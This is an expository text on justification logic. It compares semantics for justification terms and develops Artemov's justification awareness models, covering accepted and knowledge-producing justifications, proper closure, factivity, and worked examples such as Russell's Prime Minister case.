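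Another way to express sharpness is to write the missing premise into the term. Marti and Studer, in *The Internalized Disjunction Property for Intuitionistic Justification Logic*, label each application with the formula that s and t have in common. An axiom then states that if s·ᴬt justifies B, then s justifies A→B and t justifies A. They use this to show that for every term t there is a term s such that t:(A∨B) implies s:A or s:B. This would be implausible in classical logic, where a constant can justify A∨¬A when there is no reason for either side, but an intuitionistic proof of a disjunction has to establish one of the two sides. Their proof relies on sharp models because in them every complex justification can be traced back to atomic ones. The labels make this simple, but terms now contain formulas, unlike Artemov's.

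### How other semantics evaluate t:F

Basic models are one of several semantics for justification logic. The table compares these semantics by what a term stands for and when t:F is true.

| Models | What t stands for | When t:F is true |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A set of formulas | F is in the set |
| Mkrtychev | A set of formulas | F is in the set, and F is true |
| Fitting | A set of formulas at each world | F is in the set at this world, and F is true at all accessible worlds |
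| Modular | A set of formulas at each world | F is in the set at this world |
| Subset | A set of worlds, which may vary from world to world | F is true at every world in the set |

Alexey Mkrtychev introduced his models to show that the Logic of Proofs is decidable. According to Kuznets and Studer, in *Justifications, Ontology, and Conservativity*, he gave two equivalent semantics. The first uses basic models in which every t:F→F holds. The second, which he called "pre-models" and which now usually bears his name, separately checks that F is true. This check suits only logics in which justified sentences must be true.

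In Fitting's models, t:F is false if either t is not evidence for F or F fails at some world the agent considers possible. This is convenient in applications, but Kuznets and Studer object that it mixes up justification and truth. A court uses evidence to find out what is true. If something counted as evidence for a claim only when the claim was true, the court would have to know whether the claim was true before it could use the evidence.

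Artemov introduced modular models to separate the two again. In these models, whether t:F is true at a world depends only on which formulas t justifies there. Kuznets and Studer's definition still includes a condition called "justification yields belief", which requires whatever t justifies at a world to be true at all worlds accessible from it. Lehmann and Studer report that later versions drop this condition. Artemov follows the later usage in his comparison and identifies Fitting models with the modular models that satisfy the condition.

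Russell's example shows why the condition is too strong for Artemov's purposes. There is one reason to think that the late Prime Minister was Balfour and another to think that he was Bannerman. If each reason had to yield belief, both sentences would be true at every accessible world. Both cannot be true at the same world, so no world would be accessible, and the man would believe everything. In a Fitting model with at least one accessible world, one of the two justification assertions would be false, so the model would leave out one of the reasons. A basic model can include both. A JAM adds a set of accepted terms, which specifies which of them the man relies on.

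Basic models are sufficient to prove completeness. Artemov defends richer models on the grounds that they represent more kinds of epistemic situation naturally, and he therefore places his own models at the top of this hierarchy.

### Sets of worlds instead of sets of formulas

In *Subset models for justification logic*, Lehmann and Studer (2019) interpret a justification term as a set of worlds instead of a set of formulas. A term t justifies F when F is true at every world in t's set. One advantage is that a probability measure on the worlds can represent uncertain evidence.

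The difficulty is hyperintensionality. If every world obeys classical logic, F and F∧F are true at the same worlds, so every term justifies both or neither. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) describes the remedy of including impossible worlds where equivalent sentences can differ in truth value. Let x stand for a set containing one impossible world, where F is true and F∧F is false. Then x:F is true and x:(F∧F) is false, just as in the basic model above. But such an impossible world is hardly more than a list of the formulas true at it. For any set x* in a basic model, we could invent an impossible world where exactly the formulas in x* are true.

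Application is also less natural in subset models. Lehmann and Studer's first version defines s·t by combining the two terms with a special constant. The resulting set contains only worlds that belong to the sets for both s and t and are closed under modus ponens. If F→G is true throughout the set for s and F is true throughout the set for t, then G is true at all these worlds, so the application axiom holds. But s·t also justifies everything else that s or t justifies. The notice applied to the calendar would justify "today is a public holiday" as well as "the library is closed", and anything that follows from them by further uses of modus ponens. This is far from sharp, and the term no longer shows how many steps the conclusion took. Their second version keeps ordinary application, but requires definitions that they call cumbersome.

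### Intuitionistic models

Recent work on intuitionistic justification logic still starts from sets of formulas. In *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, Marin, Padhiar and Shillito use worlds that represent stages of information. What is true at one stage remains true at later ones, and the set of formulas a term justifies can only grow.

Their language also has a second kind of term, called a satisfier, for possibility. Classical modal logic can define "possibly A" as "not necessarily not A", but intuitionistic negation is too weak for this definition, so possibility needs its own terms. A satisfier stands for a situation in which A holds, while a proof term stands for a proof of A. The models interpret both kinds of term as sets of formulas. A satisfier's set must not contain ⊥, and if it contains A∨B it must contain A or B, as one would expect of a description of a situation.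 The closure condition for application is again an inclusion, so these models need not be sharp.

The logic is sound and complete with respect to both basic models and modular models, though completeness for modular models requires an axiomatically appropriate constant specification. Modular models add an accessibility relation, which does not affect whether a justification assertion is true. The relation is needed for the proof that every theorem of intuitionistic modal logic becomes a theorem of justification logic when suitable terms replace its boxes and diamonds, which connects the two logics.

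## Accepted and knowledge-producing justifications as properly closed sets

A basic model specifies which terms justify which formulas, regardless of the agent. To represent a particular agent, Artemov adds a set 𝒜 of accepted justifications and a set ℰ of knowledge-producing ones. If these could be any sets of terms, an agent might accept the library notice and the calendar but not the notice applied to the calendar, and so never conclude that the library is closed. Artemov rules this out by requiring both sets to be properly closed.

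### Proper closure

A set of terms is properly closed if it contains every constant and contains s·t whenever it contains s and t. The proper closure of a set Y is the smallest properly closed set that includes Y.

We assume for simplicity that the language has only one constant, c. We can then build the proper closure of {w} in stages, starting with w and c and repeatedly applying every term we have to every other term and to itself.

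- Stage 0: w, c.
- Stage 1 adds w·w, w·c, c·w and c·c.
- Stage 2 adds 32 more terms, such as c·[c·w], [c·w]·w and [c·w]·[c·w].

Stage 3 brings the total to 1,446 terms, and the process never ends. The proper closure of {w} is the union of all the stages. It contains exactly the terms that have no variable other than w, because every such term appears at some stage and no stage introduces a new variable. We can therefore check whether a term belongs to the closure just by looking at its variables.

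Most of these terms justify nothing. Suppose the model is sharp and w justifies only the sentence letter B. Then w·w and w·c justify nothing because B is not a conditional, and c·w justifies something only if c justifies a conditional with B as its antecedent. For example, if c justifies the axiom B→(A→B), then c·w justifies A→B.

### The definition of a JAM

A justification awareness model is a triple (*, 𝒜, ℰ), where

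- * is a basic model of J⁻(CS), for some axiomatically appropriate constant specification CS;
- 𝒜 is a properly closed set of terms, the accepted justifications;
- ℰ is a properly closed set of terms, the knowledge-producing justifications, all of which must be factive.

The agent **believes** F if t:F is true for some t in 𝒜, and **knows** F if t:F is true for some t in 𝒜∩ℰ.

The agent believes whatever he knows, because every term in 𝒜∩ℰ is in 𝒜. 𝒜 and ℰ always share the ground terms, since both contain the constants and are closed under application. Otherwise neither set restricts the other, so an agent can accept a bad justification and ignore a good one.

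**Theorem.** 𝒜∩ℰ is properly closed.

**Proof.** Every constant is in both 𝒜 and ℰ, and so in 𝒜∩ℰ. If s and t are in 𝒜∩ℰ, then s·t is in 𝒜 because 𝒜 is closed under application, and it is in ℰ because ℰ is too. So s·t is in 𝒜∩ℰ. ∎

The union of the two sets need not be properly closed. If 𝒜 is the proper closure of {x} and ℰ is the proper closure of {y}, then x and y are both in 𝒜∪ℰ, but x·y is in neither set.

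**Theorem.** If the agent believes F→G and F, he believes G. If he knows F→G and F, he knows G.

**Proof.** Suppose he believes F→G and F. Then there are terms s and t in 𝒜 such that s:(F→G) and t:F are true. The application axiom makes [s·t]:G true, and s·t is in 𝒜 because 𝒜 is closed under application. So he believes G. The proof for knowledge is the same with 𝒜∩ℰ in place of 𝒜, by the previous theorem. ∎

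The constants give the agent knowledge of every theorem of J⁻(CS), because by internalization each theorem has a ground term that justifies it, and all ground terms are in 𝒜∩ℰ. Since his beliefs are also closed under modus ponens, he believes everything that follows in J⁻(CS) from what he believes, and the same holds for knowledge.

As a result, belief and knowledge in a JAM are not hyperintensional, although justification assertions are. Applying a suitable ground term to an accepted justification for F gives an accepted justification for any provably equivalent sentence G, so the agent cannot believe one without the other. This holds even if the term for G is very long, because 𝒜 has no limit on term length.

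### Agents who accept less

Both parts of the definition of "properly closed" are needed even for simple inferences. The museum visitor accepts the website x as a reason for A, "the museum is open today", and the guidebook y as a reason for B, "the museum has a café". Suppose the model is sharp and x and y justify nothing else. If her accepted set contained x, y and all the constants, but no compound terms, she would believe A, B and every axiom, but not A∧B. If the set were closed under application but contained no constants, she would still not believe A∧B, because she would lack the constant from which its derivation starts.

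An agent without constants can still reason from conditionals that her other evidence supplies. She can apply the library notice to the calendar and conclude that the library is closed. But if she sees that the library is open, she cannot conclude that today is not a public holiday, because she has no reason for the logical principle (P→Q)→(¬Q→¬P).

In a footnote, Artemov mentions smaller accepted sets as a way to represent a sceptic who does not accept all logical axioms as justified, and leaves them for further study. The sceptic's beliefs depend on which constants she rejects. Suppose the classical axioms consist of axioms for intuitionistic logic together with ¬¬F→F, and each constant justifies at most one axiom. A sceptic could accept every constant except those that justify instances of ¬¬F→F. Her accepted set can still be closed under application, and if it is, her beliefs are closed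 under modus ponens and include every theorem of intuitionistic logic. But in a sharp model she does not believe P∨¬P unless she has some other reason for it. Without one, she does not know it either, even though ℰ contains a term that justifies it.

Rejecting the constants for the application axiom would make less difference. The sceptic would no longer believe every instance of the axiom, but she would go on combining her reasons, because her accepted set would still be closed under application.

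A smaller accepted set, unlike an empty constant specification, leaves the justifications for the axioms in the model, but the sceptic does not rely on them. We can therefore describe a less sceptical agent without changing the basic model.

### Conflicting reasons

Let P be "the museum is open on Mondays". The website, w₁, is a reason for P, and a sign on the door, w₂, is a reason for ¬P. A basic model can make both w₁:P and w₂:¬P true. The difficulty arises when an agent accepts both reasons. Let c be a constant that justifies P→(¬P→⊥). (If this formula is not an axiom, a ground term can take the place of c.)

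1. c:(P→(¬P→⊥)). From the constant specification.
2. [c·w₁]:(¬P→⊥). Application, from 1 and w₁:P.
3. [[c·w₁]·w₂]:⊥. Application, from 2 and w₂:¬P.

The accepted set contains c, w₁ and w₂, so it also contains [[c·w₁]·w₂], and the agent believes ⊥. Since ⊥→F is a theorem for every formula F, he then believes every sentence.

Although he believes every sentence, he knows only true ones. Because ⊥ is false, no factive term justifies it, so ℰ cannot contain both w₁ and w₂. If he also accepts a knowledge-producing reason for some other sentence Q, he still knows Q.

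It is hard to accept that someone who trusts both the website and the sign thereby believes that the moon is made of cheese. To prevent this, we can require 𝒜 to be consistent, meaning that no accepted term justifies ⊥. Artemov leaves this requirement optional. If we impose it, the agent can accept the website, the sign or neither, but not both. He cannot keep both and reject only [[c·w₁]·w₂], because closure under application would put that term back. The definition does not determine which reason he should give up.

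Comparing reasons in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose x justifies P→Q, y justifies P, and z justifies ¬Q. Any two may be consistent with each other, but an agent who accepts all three believes ⊥.

Alternatively, the agent could keep both reasons without combining them. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) proposes a logic in which an agent is a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, which may contradict the others. We could adapt this to justifications by replacing 𝒜 with several properly closed sets, one containing w₁ and another containing w₂. The agent would believe P on the basis of one set and ¬P on the basis of the other, but neither set would contain a justification of ⊥. However, belief would no longer be closed under modus ponens when the premises come from different sets.

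### Why terms are accepted, not pairs

Giordani's agent admits a reason for a particular sentence. We could build this into a JAM by making 𝒜 a set of pairs (t,F). Closure under application would then mean that if (s,F→G) and (t,F) are in 𝒜, so is (s·t,G).

Artemov prefers to treat justifications as objects in their own right, and gets the same effect by making the model injective. If a proof p establishes both F and another formula, he suggests using the pair (p,F) as a new justification that supports only F. The formula then helps identify the justification, and the accepted set can remain a set of terms.

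This loses nothing in a sharp injective model, because accepting a term amounts to accepting it for the one formula it justifies. Terms that justify nothing can be ignored, because in a sharp model any compound containing one also justifies nothing.

The definition of a JAM does not require injectivity, however, and without it the choice of terms can matter. If one term stands for the whole newspaper that got the election right and the football score wrong, that term is not factive, so it cannot be in ℰ. A reader then cannot know the election result from the newspaper, however reliable it is about politics. Separate terms for the two reports solve this problem, but the model then does not show that both come from the same newspaper, or that it would be odd for an agent to accept one and reject the other.

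### Restricting sentences instead of reasons

Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures, to which the name of Artemov's models alludes, restrict sentences instead. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes them as possible-worlds models that also give each agent, at each world, a set of formulas he is aware of. An agent implicitly knows F if F is true at all accessible worlds, and explicitly knows F if F is also in his awareness set.

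The awareness set can contain any formulas, which leads to some strange results. Suppose A and B are true at all accessible worlds, and the awareness set contains A∧B but neither A nor B. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the agent knows A∧B without knowing A or B. This cannot happen in a JAM, because if t is an accepted, knowledge-producing justification for A∧B, and d is a ground term that justifies A∧B→A, then d·t is an accepted, knowledge-producing justification for A.

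The freedom to choose any awareness set can be useful. Schipper suggests that it could represent the effect of the order of search engine results, since someone may stop reading before reaching the most relevant one. If a conjunction represents a list, an agent can be aware of A∧B but not of B∧A, whereas an agent in a JAM who believes either conjunction must believe the other.

A common restriction removes the strange results by making an agent aware of a formula exactly when he is aware of every sentence letter in it. Anyone aware of A∧B is then aware of A. Explicit knowledge also becomes closed under modus ponens, as Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2021) note in *Awareness Logic*, because someone aware of F→G is aware of every letter in G. So Fagin and Halpern's approach can keep closure, but it needs an extra condition to do so.

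Even with this condition, an awareness set filters only the conclusion of an argument. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, give the example of two students who have to say whether a certain angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. The answer requires three facts: the ratio of the sides in a 30°–60°–90° triangle, the theorem that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, and the equality of the angles opposite equal sides. Both students have learned all three, but the exterior angle theorem does not occur to one of them, so she cannot complete the proof. She still understands the question, so she is aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees". That sentence also follows from what she implicitly knows, so on Fagin and Halpern's definition she explicitly knows the answer.

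Kubono and Tojo solve this by changing which worlds explicit knowledge depends on. In their model, two worlds look the same to the student if they differ only in sentences she is unaware of. She cannot tell the actual world from one where the intermediate result that depends on the missing theorem is false, and from that world she cannot exclude a third, where the angle is not 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge requires truth at every world she can reach by such steps, so she does not explicitly know the answer.

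A JAM can represent her situation more directly by giving each of the three facts its own variable, with x₂ for the exterior angle theorem, and adding variables for what the students can see in the diagram. Her accepted set is then the proper closure of all these variables except x₂. No accepted term contains x₂, so in a sharp model she does not believe that the angle is 30 degrees unless this follows from her other premises.

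This works because we generated the accepted set from variables. A properly closed set must contain s·t if it contains s and t, but it can contain s·t without containing s or t. The proper closure of {x·y}, for instance, contains neither x nor y. If we put the whole compound term for the answer into the student's accepted set, she would believe the answer without accepting x₂. That might describe someone who copies a result from a textbook without following its proof, but not someone who works out the answer herself.

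JAMs are less suitable for representing a lack of concepts. In Schipper's example, the potential buyer of a firm has never thought of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value of its shares. In an awareness structure, no formula about the lawsuit is in the buyer's awareness set. In a JAM, she accepts every ground term, and some ground term justifies "there will be a lawsuit or there will not", so she believes this sentence. The model can represent that she has no reason to expect a lawsuit, but not that the possibility has never occurred to her.

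### Terms as actions

Sedlár (2013), in *Justifications, awareness and epistemic dynamics*, connects the two traditions in another way, with "group justification models" for the Logic of Proofs, which develop Fitting's models and are a special case of awareness models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sedlár treats the Logic of Proofs as a modal logic with many agents, whose terms stand for the agents or, more accurately, their actions. On this reading, t:F is about what the action t makes known, and application combines the results of two actions.

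Under this reading, 𝒜 in a JAM is a set of actions such as looking at a calendar or reading a notice. Closure under application is also more clearly a strong assumption, because a JAM does not distinguish the actions an agent has performed from those he could perform by combining them. It therefore describes what he could conclude after finishing all his reasoning.

### What the formulas cannot express

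A JAM includes no account of why a justification belongs to 𝒜 or ℰ, so any properly closed sets are allowed, as long as the terms in ℰ are factive and, if we require it, 𝒜 is consistent. For example, the definition allows ℰ to contain only the ground terms. In a sharp model whose constants justify only axioms, the agent would then know the theorems of J⁻(CS) and nothing else, however good his evidence about the world was.

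The language also has no formula meaning "t is in 𝒜" or "t is in ℰ". It cannot express "the agent believes F" either, because that means t:F holds for some accepted term t, and the language has no quantifiers over terms. Whether a formula is true depends only on the basic model, so if the man in Russell's story came to rely on r instead of w, he would know what he had previously only believed, but no formula would change its truth value.

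An agent in a JAM can have beliefs about what justifies what, since t:F is a formula, but the language cannot express his beliefs about which reasons he accepts or which are good enough for knowledge. Artemov's open questions include whether an agent can check that a justification is knowledge-producing, and whether several agents know which justifications the others accept. We would need a richer language to state possible answers as formulas.

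Awareness logic already has an operator for "the agent is aware of F", but its standard propositional versions cannot express that an agent knows there are facts of which he is unaware, unless there is a particular fact of which he knows he is unaware. Halpern and Rêgo (2006) point out this limitation in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* and add quantifiers to overcome it. An operator for "the agent accepts t" would have a similar limitation. Many people believe that at least one of the reasons they rely on is bad but cannot say which, and expressing that belief in general would require quantifiers over terms.

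## Why knowledge-producing justifications must be factive

A JAM places one condition on ℰ besides proper closure: every term in it must be factive. A term t is factive in a model when

t:F→F

is true for every formula F. In a basic model, this means that every formula in t* is true. A calendar that marks today as a public holiday is factive only if today is a public holiday and everything else it justifies is also true. A term that justifies nothing is factive, because t:F is then false for every F.

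Factivity resembles the truth axiom □F→F, but it applies to each term separately, whereas the box covers all of an agent's knowledge at once. Whether a term is factive also depends on the facts. If t justifies only the sentence letter P, then t is factive in a model where P is true, but not in an otherwise identical model where P is false.

### Consequences for knowledge

**Theorem.** Whatever the agent knows is true.

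**Proof.** Suppose he knows F. Then t:F is true for some t in 𝒜∩ℰ. Since t is in ℰ, t:F→F is also true, and so F is true. ∎

**Theorem.** If s and t are in ℰ, then s:F and t:¬F are not both true.

**Proof.** If they were, factivity would make both F and ¬F true in the same model. ∎

The same argument covers any number of reasons. All the formulas that terms in ℰ justify are true in the same model, so no set of them leads to a contradiction. The formulas that accepted justifications support have no such guarantee of consistency.

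Consistency, which we can require of 𝒜, is too weak a condition for ℰ. A calendar with the wrong date for a public holiday may be consistent with everything else an agent accepts. If consistency were the only condition, the agent could "know" that today is a public holiday when it is not. Factivity (t:F→F) is stronger than consistency (t:⊥→⊥), which is the special case where F is ⊥.

### Logics in which every justification is factive

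Many justification logics make t:F→F an axiom for every term t. Adding this axiom to J, the logic with application and sum, gives JT, and adding proof checking to JT gives LP, the Logic of Proofs. Kuznets and Studer prove that such logics are sound and complete for basic models in which every term is factive. In their possible-worlds models, factivity follows from "justification yields belief" if every world is accessible from itself.

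The axiom is correct for mathematical proofs, since a false sentence has no proof, but it is too strong for reasons in general. Let C be "the late Prime Minister was Mr. Balfour", and let v be a newspaper article naming Balfour that the man in Russell's example has read. JT proves v:C→C. Since C is false, v:C is false too, so the article is not a reason for C, not even a misleading one. Gettier's cases assume that a person can be justified in believing something false, which JT rules out. If every belief needs a justification, "justified true belief" means the same in JT as "justified belief".

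JT also rules out conflicting reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes for LP that t:F and u:¬F can never both be true. If the website lists the museum as open on Mondays and the sign lists it as closed, they cannot both be justifications, even for two different people.

A weaker logic, JD, has the axiom ¬t:⊥ instead. It allows v to justify C although C is false. But JD still excludes conflicting reasons if the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, because a ground term can then combine a justification of F with a justification of ¬F into a justification of ⊥. For example, there could not be both a reason to think that the late Prime Minister was Balfour and a reason to think that he was not. Artemov's models impose neither axiom on all terms, so they can include both misleading and conflicting reasons, as long as ℰ contains only factive terms.

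This choice also affects what the agent knows about his reasons. In JT, an axiomatically appropriate list has a constant for every instance of t:F→F, which gives the agent a reason to believe that none of his reasons is wrong. In a JAM, factivity holds in the model, but the agent may not know that it does. For example, an agent who accepts only ground terms may know only the theorems of J⁻(CS). If a variable x is in ℰ, x:P→P is true, but such an agent does not know it because it is not a theorem.

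The language of a JAM has no formula for "t is in ℰ", so it cannot state that only certain terms have to be factive. Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, include such a formula in their logic. For each reason r, the letter r is also a formula, meaning "r is an adequate reason". Their axiom r:F→(r→F) means that if r is adequate and supports F, then F is true. An inadequate reason may support falsehoods, but it may also support only truths.

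### Factivity and application

The usual way to specify ℰ is to choose a few variables and take their proper closure. This closure is infinite, but in a sharp model we only have to check the variables and the constants.

**Theorem.** In a sharp model, if all constants and all terms in a set Y are factive, then every term in the proper closure of Y is factive.

**Proof.** The proof is by induction on the stages in which we build the closure. The terms at stage 0 are the constants and the members of Y, which are factive by assumption. Now suppose that all terms up to some stage are factive. Each new term at the next stage has the form s·t, where s and t come from earlier stages. Suppose [s·t]:G is true. Since the model is sharp, there is a formula F such that s:(F→G) and t:F are true. Since s and t are factive, F→G and F are true, and therefore so is G. This shows that s·t is factive. ∎

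Therefore, if the constants of a sharp model are factive, the set of all its factive terms is properly closed and so is the largest possible ℰ.

The converse of the theorem fails, because a compound term can be factive even if one of its parts is not. Suppose the calendar wrongly marks today as a public holiday, but the library is closed because of a burst pipe. The notice applied to the calendar justifies only "the library is closed", which is true, so this compound term is factive even though the calendar is not.

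A JAM need not be sharp, and without sharpness the theorem fails. The following example adapts a model that Artemov uses for another purpose. Let x* = {P→Q} and y* = {P}, where P and Q are true. Let the constants justify only axioms, and let every compound term justify every formula, so that the closure condition holds. Both x and y are factive, but x·y is not, because it justifies ⊥ as well as Q. If the definition of a JAM required only variables and constants to be factive, ℰ could be the proper closure of {x, y}, and an agent who accepted x and y would know ⊥. The definition prevents this by requiring every term in ℰ to be factive, including the compound ones.

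A single faulty combination can prevent two good reasons from both belonging to ℰ. Let x be the library notice and y an accurate calendar. Suppose that x·y justifies "the library is closed" and also the false sentence "the library owns a Gutenberg Bible". Suppose also that the constants justify only axioms and that the sharpness equation determines the sets for all other compound terms. Then the proper closures of {x} and {y} are each a possible ℰ, but no possible ℰ contains both x and y, because it would also have to contain x·y. This model therefore has no largest ℰ, and whoever builds it has to leave out either the notice or the calendar, although neither supports anything false by itself.

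### Why constants must be factive

Since ℰ contains every constant, every constant must be factive. The axioms in a constant specification are all true in any model of J⁻(CS), so a constant that justifies only axioms is factive, even under the total specification, where it justifies infinitely many of them.

However, a constant specification lists only the formulas that a constant must justify, so in a basic model the constant c may also justify a false sentence letter. Such a model is still a model of J⁻(CS), but no choice of ℰ makes it a JAM.

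The same is true if any other ground term is not factive, because every properly closed set contains all ground terms. If all ground terms are factive, they form the smallest possible ℰ. In the model where every compound term justifies every formula, c·c justifies ⊥ and so is not factive. This model therefore cannot be part of a JAM, whatever other reasons the agent has.

### Induced factivity

Factivity excludes any reason that supports something false, but it cannot exclude a bad reason whose conclusions are all true. Russell's example contains such a reason. Artemov (2008), in *The Logic of Justification*, analysed the example before he introduced the sets 𝒜 and ℰ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an analysis that starts from three assumptions:

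w:B, r:B, r:B→B.

As before, w is the wrong reason for B (Balfour) and r is the right one (Bannerman). The third assumption makes r factive with respect to B. There is no such assumption about w, but the corresponding formula follows anyway:

1. r:B. Assumption.
2. r:B→B. Assumption.
3. B. Modus ponens, from 1 and 2.
4. B→(w:B→B). Propositional axiom.
5. w:B→B. Modus ponens, from 3 and 4.

The encyclopedia calls this "induced factivity". The derivation never uses the assumption w:B, so we could replace w in lines 4 and 5 with any other term, including one unrelated to B. The arrow is a material conditional, which is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, so once B is true, t:B→B is true for every t. The formula does not mean that B is true because of t, or that t is a reliable guide to B.

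An agent can know a conditional such as w:B→B without learning anything about the reason w. Suppose he knows B on the basis of r. Some ground term justifies B→(w:B→B), and applying that term to r gives him knowledge of w:B→B.

In an injective model, if t justifies only one formula, F, then t is factive exactly when F is true, so factivity requires nothing beyond the truth of the conclusion. In Artemov's JAM for Russell's example, w justifies only B and every term is factive, so the man would know B if ℰ contained all factive terms.

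If w also justified the false sentence "the late Prime Minister was Mr. Balfour", w would not be factive and could not belong to ℰ. So the reasons that factivity excludes depend on how finely the model divides them. For example, if each newspaper report has its own term, factivity does not exclude a made-up election report that happens to be true, even if the same newspaper gets a football score wrong.

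### Testing for induced factivity

To distinguish the factivity of w from that of r, the encyclopedia removes the assumption r:B and asks whether w:B→B still follows. The remaining assumptions are w:B and r:B→B. A countermodel with a single world shows that it does not follow. No world is accessible from this one, so the truth of t:F depends only on whether t is evidence for F, as in a basic model. Let B be false, let r justify every formula except B, and let every other term justify every formula. Then:

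- w:B is true.
- r:B→B is true, because r:B is false.
- w:B→B is false, because w:B is true and B is false.

The closure condition holds because every compound term justifies every formula.

In this model, r is a poor reason because it justifies ⊥, but the result does not depend on that. Let B be false again, let w justify only B, and let r and all other variables justify nothing. Let the constants justify only axioms, and use the sharpness equation to calculate what the remaining terms justify. Then r and every ground term are factive for every formula. But w:B→B is still false, so even the stronger assumption that r is factive for every formula does not make w factive.

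The test shows that the derivation of w:B→B depends on r:B. We still have r:B→B after removing r:B, but only because we assumed it. If we had instead assumed w:B→B and removed w:B, the same test would have classified w as the factive reason and r as the one with induced factivity. The test therefore shows which reason we assumed to be factive, but not whether we chose the right one.

The result also depends on how we write the assumptions. The original three are logically equivalent to w:B, r:B and B. If we remove r:B from this second set, B remains, and w:B→B follows from it. Adding B as a separate assumption would be natural, because in Russell's story the name did begin with a B, but the test works only if B is derived only through r.

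It also does not explain why thinking of Bannerman is a good reason for B and thinking of Balfour is not. A JAM can only record the difference, by leaving w out of ℰ even if w is factive.

### Factivity as a counterfactual

Another response is to replace the material conditional. *Justification logics with counterfactual and relevant conditionals* (Ghari, 2025) extends the language of LP with a conditional F > G, "if F were true, G would be true". This conditional is true at a world when G is true at all the most similar worlds where F is true. The factivity axiom becomes t:F > F, meaning that if t were a justification for F, F would be true.

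With this conditional, the truth of B no longer guarantees that w:B > B. Suppose a model has two worlds. In the actual world, B is true and both w and r justify it. In the other, as in the sharp countermodel above, B is false, w still justifies B, and r justifies nothing. Suppose also that both worlds are most similar to the actual world among those where w justifies B. Then w:B > B is false at the actual world, because B is false at the other one. But r:B > B is true there, because r justifies B only at the actual world, where B is true.

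This depends on Ghari's semantics, in which a world where the antecedent is true must be among the worlds most similar to itself, but need not be the only one. In David Lewis's standard logic of counterfactuals, no other world is as similar to a world as that world itself, so F > G is true wherever F and G are both true. Under that condition, w:B > B would be true wherever w:B and B are both true, and induced factivity would return.

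Ghari's own logic does not separate w from r, because t:F > F is an axiom for all terms. This axiom implies t:F→F, so justified false beliefs are as impossible as in LP. To separate the two reasons, we would have to drop the axiom and require t:F > F only for terms in ℰ. Whether w belongs to ℰ would depend on whether a world where w misleads the man is similar enough to the actual one. Whoever builds the model would have to decide this beforehand, just as someone had to add the Gladstone world to the modal model by hand.

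## Russell, Gettier and the red barn worked through

Artemov's model of Russell's example uses a language with one sentence letter, B, and two variables, w and r. The model is defined as follows.

- B is true.
- w* = {B} and r* = {B}.
- The constant cₙ justifies the axiom whose number is n. If n is not the number of an axiom, cₙ justifies nothing.
- Compound terms justify exactly what the sharpness equation gives them.
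- 𝒜 is the proper closure of {w}.
- ℰ is the proper closure of {r}.

The choice for the constants looks circular, because "axiom" here includes the assertions in the constant specification. To know whether c₅:G is an axiom, we have to know whether c₅ justifies G. Artemov avoids the circle by numbering the formulas so that each has a larger number than any constant in it. If we go through the numbers in order, we settle what c₅ justifies before we reach a formula that mentions c₅.

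These choices give a JAM. The application axiom holds because the model is sharp. The constants justify only axioms, and w and r justify only B. All of these formulas are true, so every term in the model, including those in ℰ, is factive, and 𝒜 is consistent.

**Theorem.** In this model, B is true, w justifies B and the man believes B, but he does not know B.

**Proof.** We stipulated the first two claims, and he believes B because w is in 𝒜. We still have to show that no term in 𝒜∩ℰ justifies B.

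1. Every term in 𝒜∩ℰ is ground. Terms in 𝒜 have no variable other than w, and terms in ℰ have no variable other than r, so a term in both sets has no variables at all.
2. Now make B false and leave the sets for the constants and variables as they are. The sets for compound terms do not change either. To calculate (s·t)* we compare the formulas in s* and t* as they are written, and the truth value of B plays no part.
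3. Every ground term is factive in the changed model too. The constants still justify only axioms. The logical axioms are true in any model of J⁻, and the listed assertions are true because the constants justify the same formulas as before. Since the model is sharp, factivity extends from the constants to all ground terms.
4. Suppose that some ground term g justified B in the original model. By step 2, g would justify B in the changed model, and by step 3, B would be true there. But we made B false, so there is no such g. ∎

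At step 4 the preprint cites its Lemma 1, which states that every term is factive. That lemma holds only in the original model, because w and r justify a falsehood once B is false. The proof needs Lemma 3 (step 3 above) instead, but the slip does not affect the theorem.

Since only ground terms give him knowledge, the man knows exactly the theorems of J⁻(CS). He believes whatever follows from them together with B.

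### Where the verdict comes from

The terms w and r justify the same formula, and both are factive. Exchanging the two letters throughout the basic model would leave it unchanged. We could therefore equally well choose the proper closure of {w} as ℰ, and the man would then know B, as he would if ℰ contained all factive terms. The theorem depends on our decision to treat Bannerman as the good reason and Balfour as the bad one.

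The model is still more informative than the modal model of the story, because we can change what the man accepts without changing his evidence. Suppose he comes to accept r as well as w. Then 𝒜 is the proper closure of {w, r}, 𝒜∩ℰ is the proper closure of {r}, and he knows B through r. If r were missing from the model, we could not say that he had come to rely on a reason that already existed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Justification Logic* raises two doubts about the story. One is that the Prime Minister's surname was Campbell-Bannerman, which begins with C. With that surname, B is false, r is not factive, and the man has a false belief. The other is that the two reasons exclude each other, since there was only one late Prime Minister. Readers who find this troubling can replace "Prime Minister" with "member of the Cabinet". Artemov's model does not need this change,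 because w and r justify only B in it, so the conflict between Balfour and Bannerman never appears.

### Cancelling the sixes

Neither doubt applies to the equation 16/64 = 1/4, which Artemov saw on a door at Cornell with the sixes struck out. We can use the same model, with B as the equation, w as a pupil's striking out of the sixes, and r as the division of the numerator and denominator by 16.

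With this reading, step 2 of the proof makes a true equation false. This is harmless because J⁻(CS) has no axioms of arithmetic and treats B as an arbitrary sentence letter. But if we added axioms for arithmetic and gave each a constant, some ground term would justify 16/64 = 1/4. Every agent accepts all ground terms, so the pupil would know the equation however she had reached it. A JAM can therefore represent bad reasoning about a piece of mathematics only if the constants do not already supply a good proof of it.

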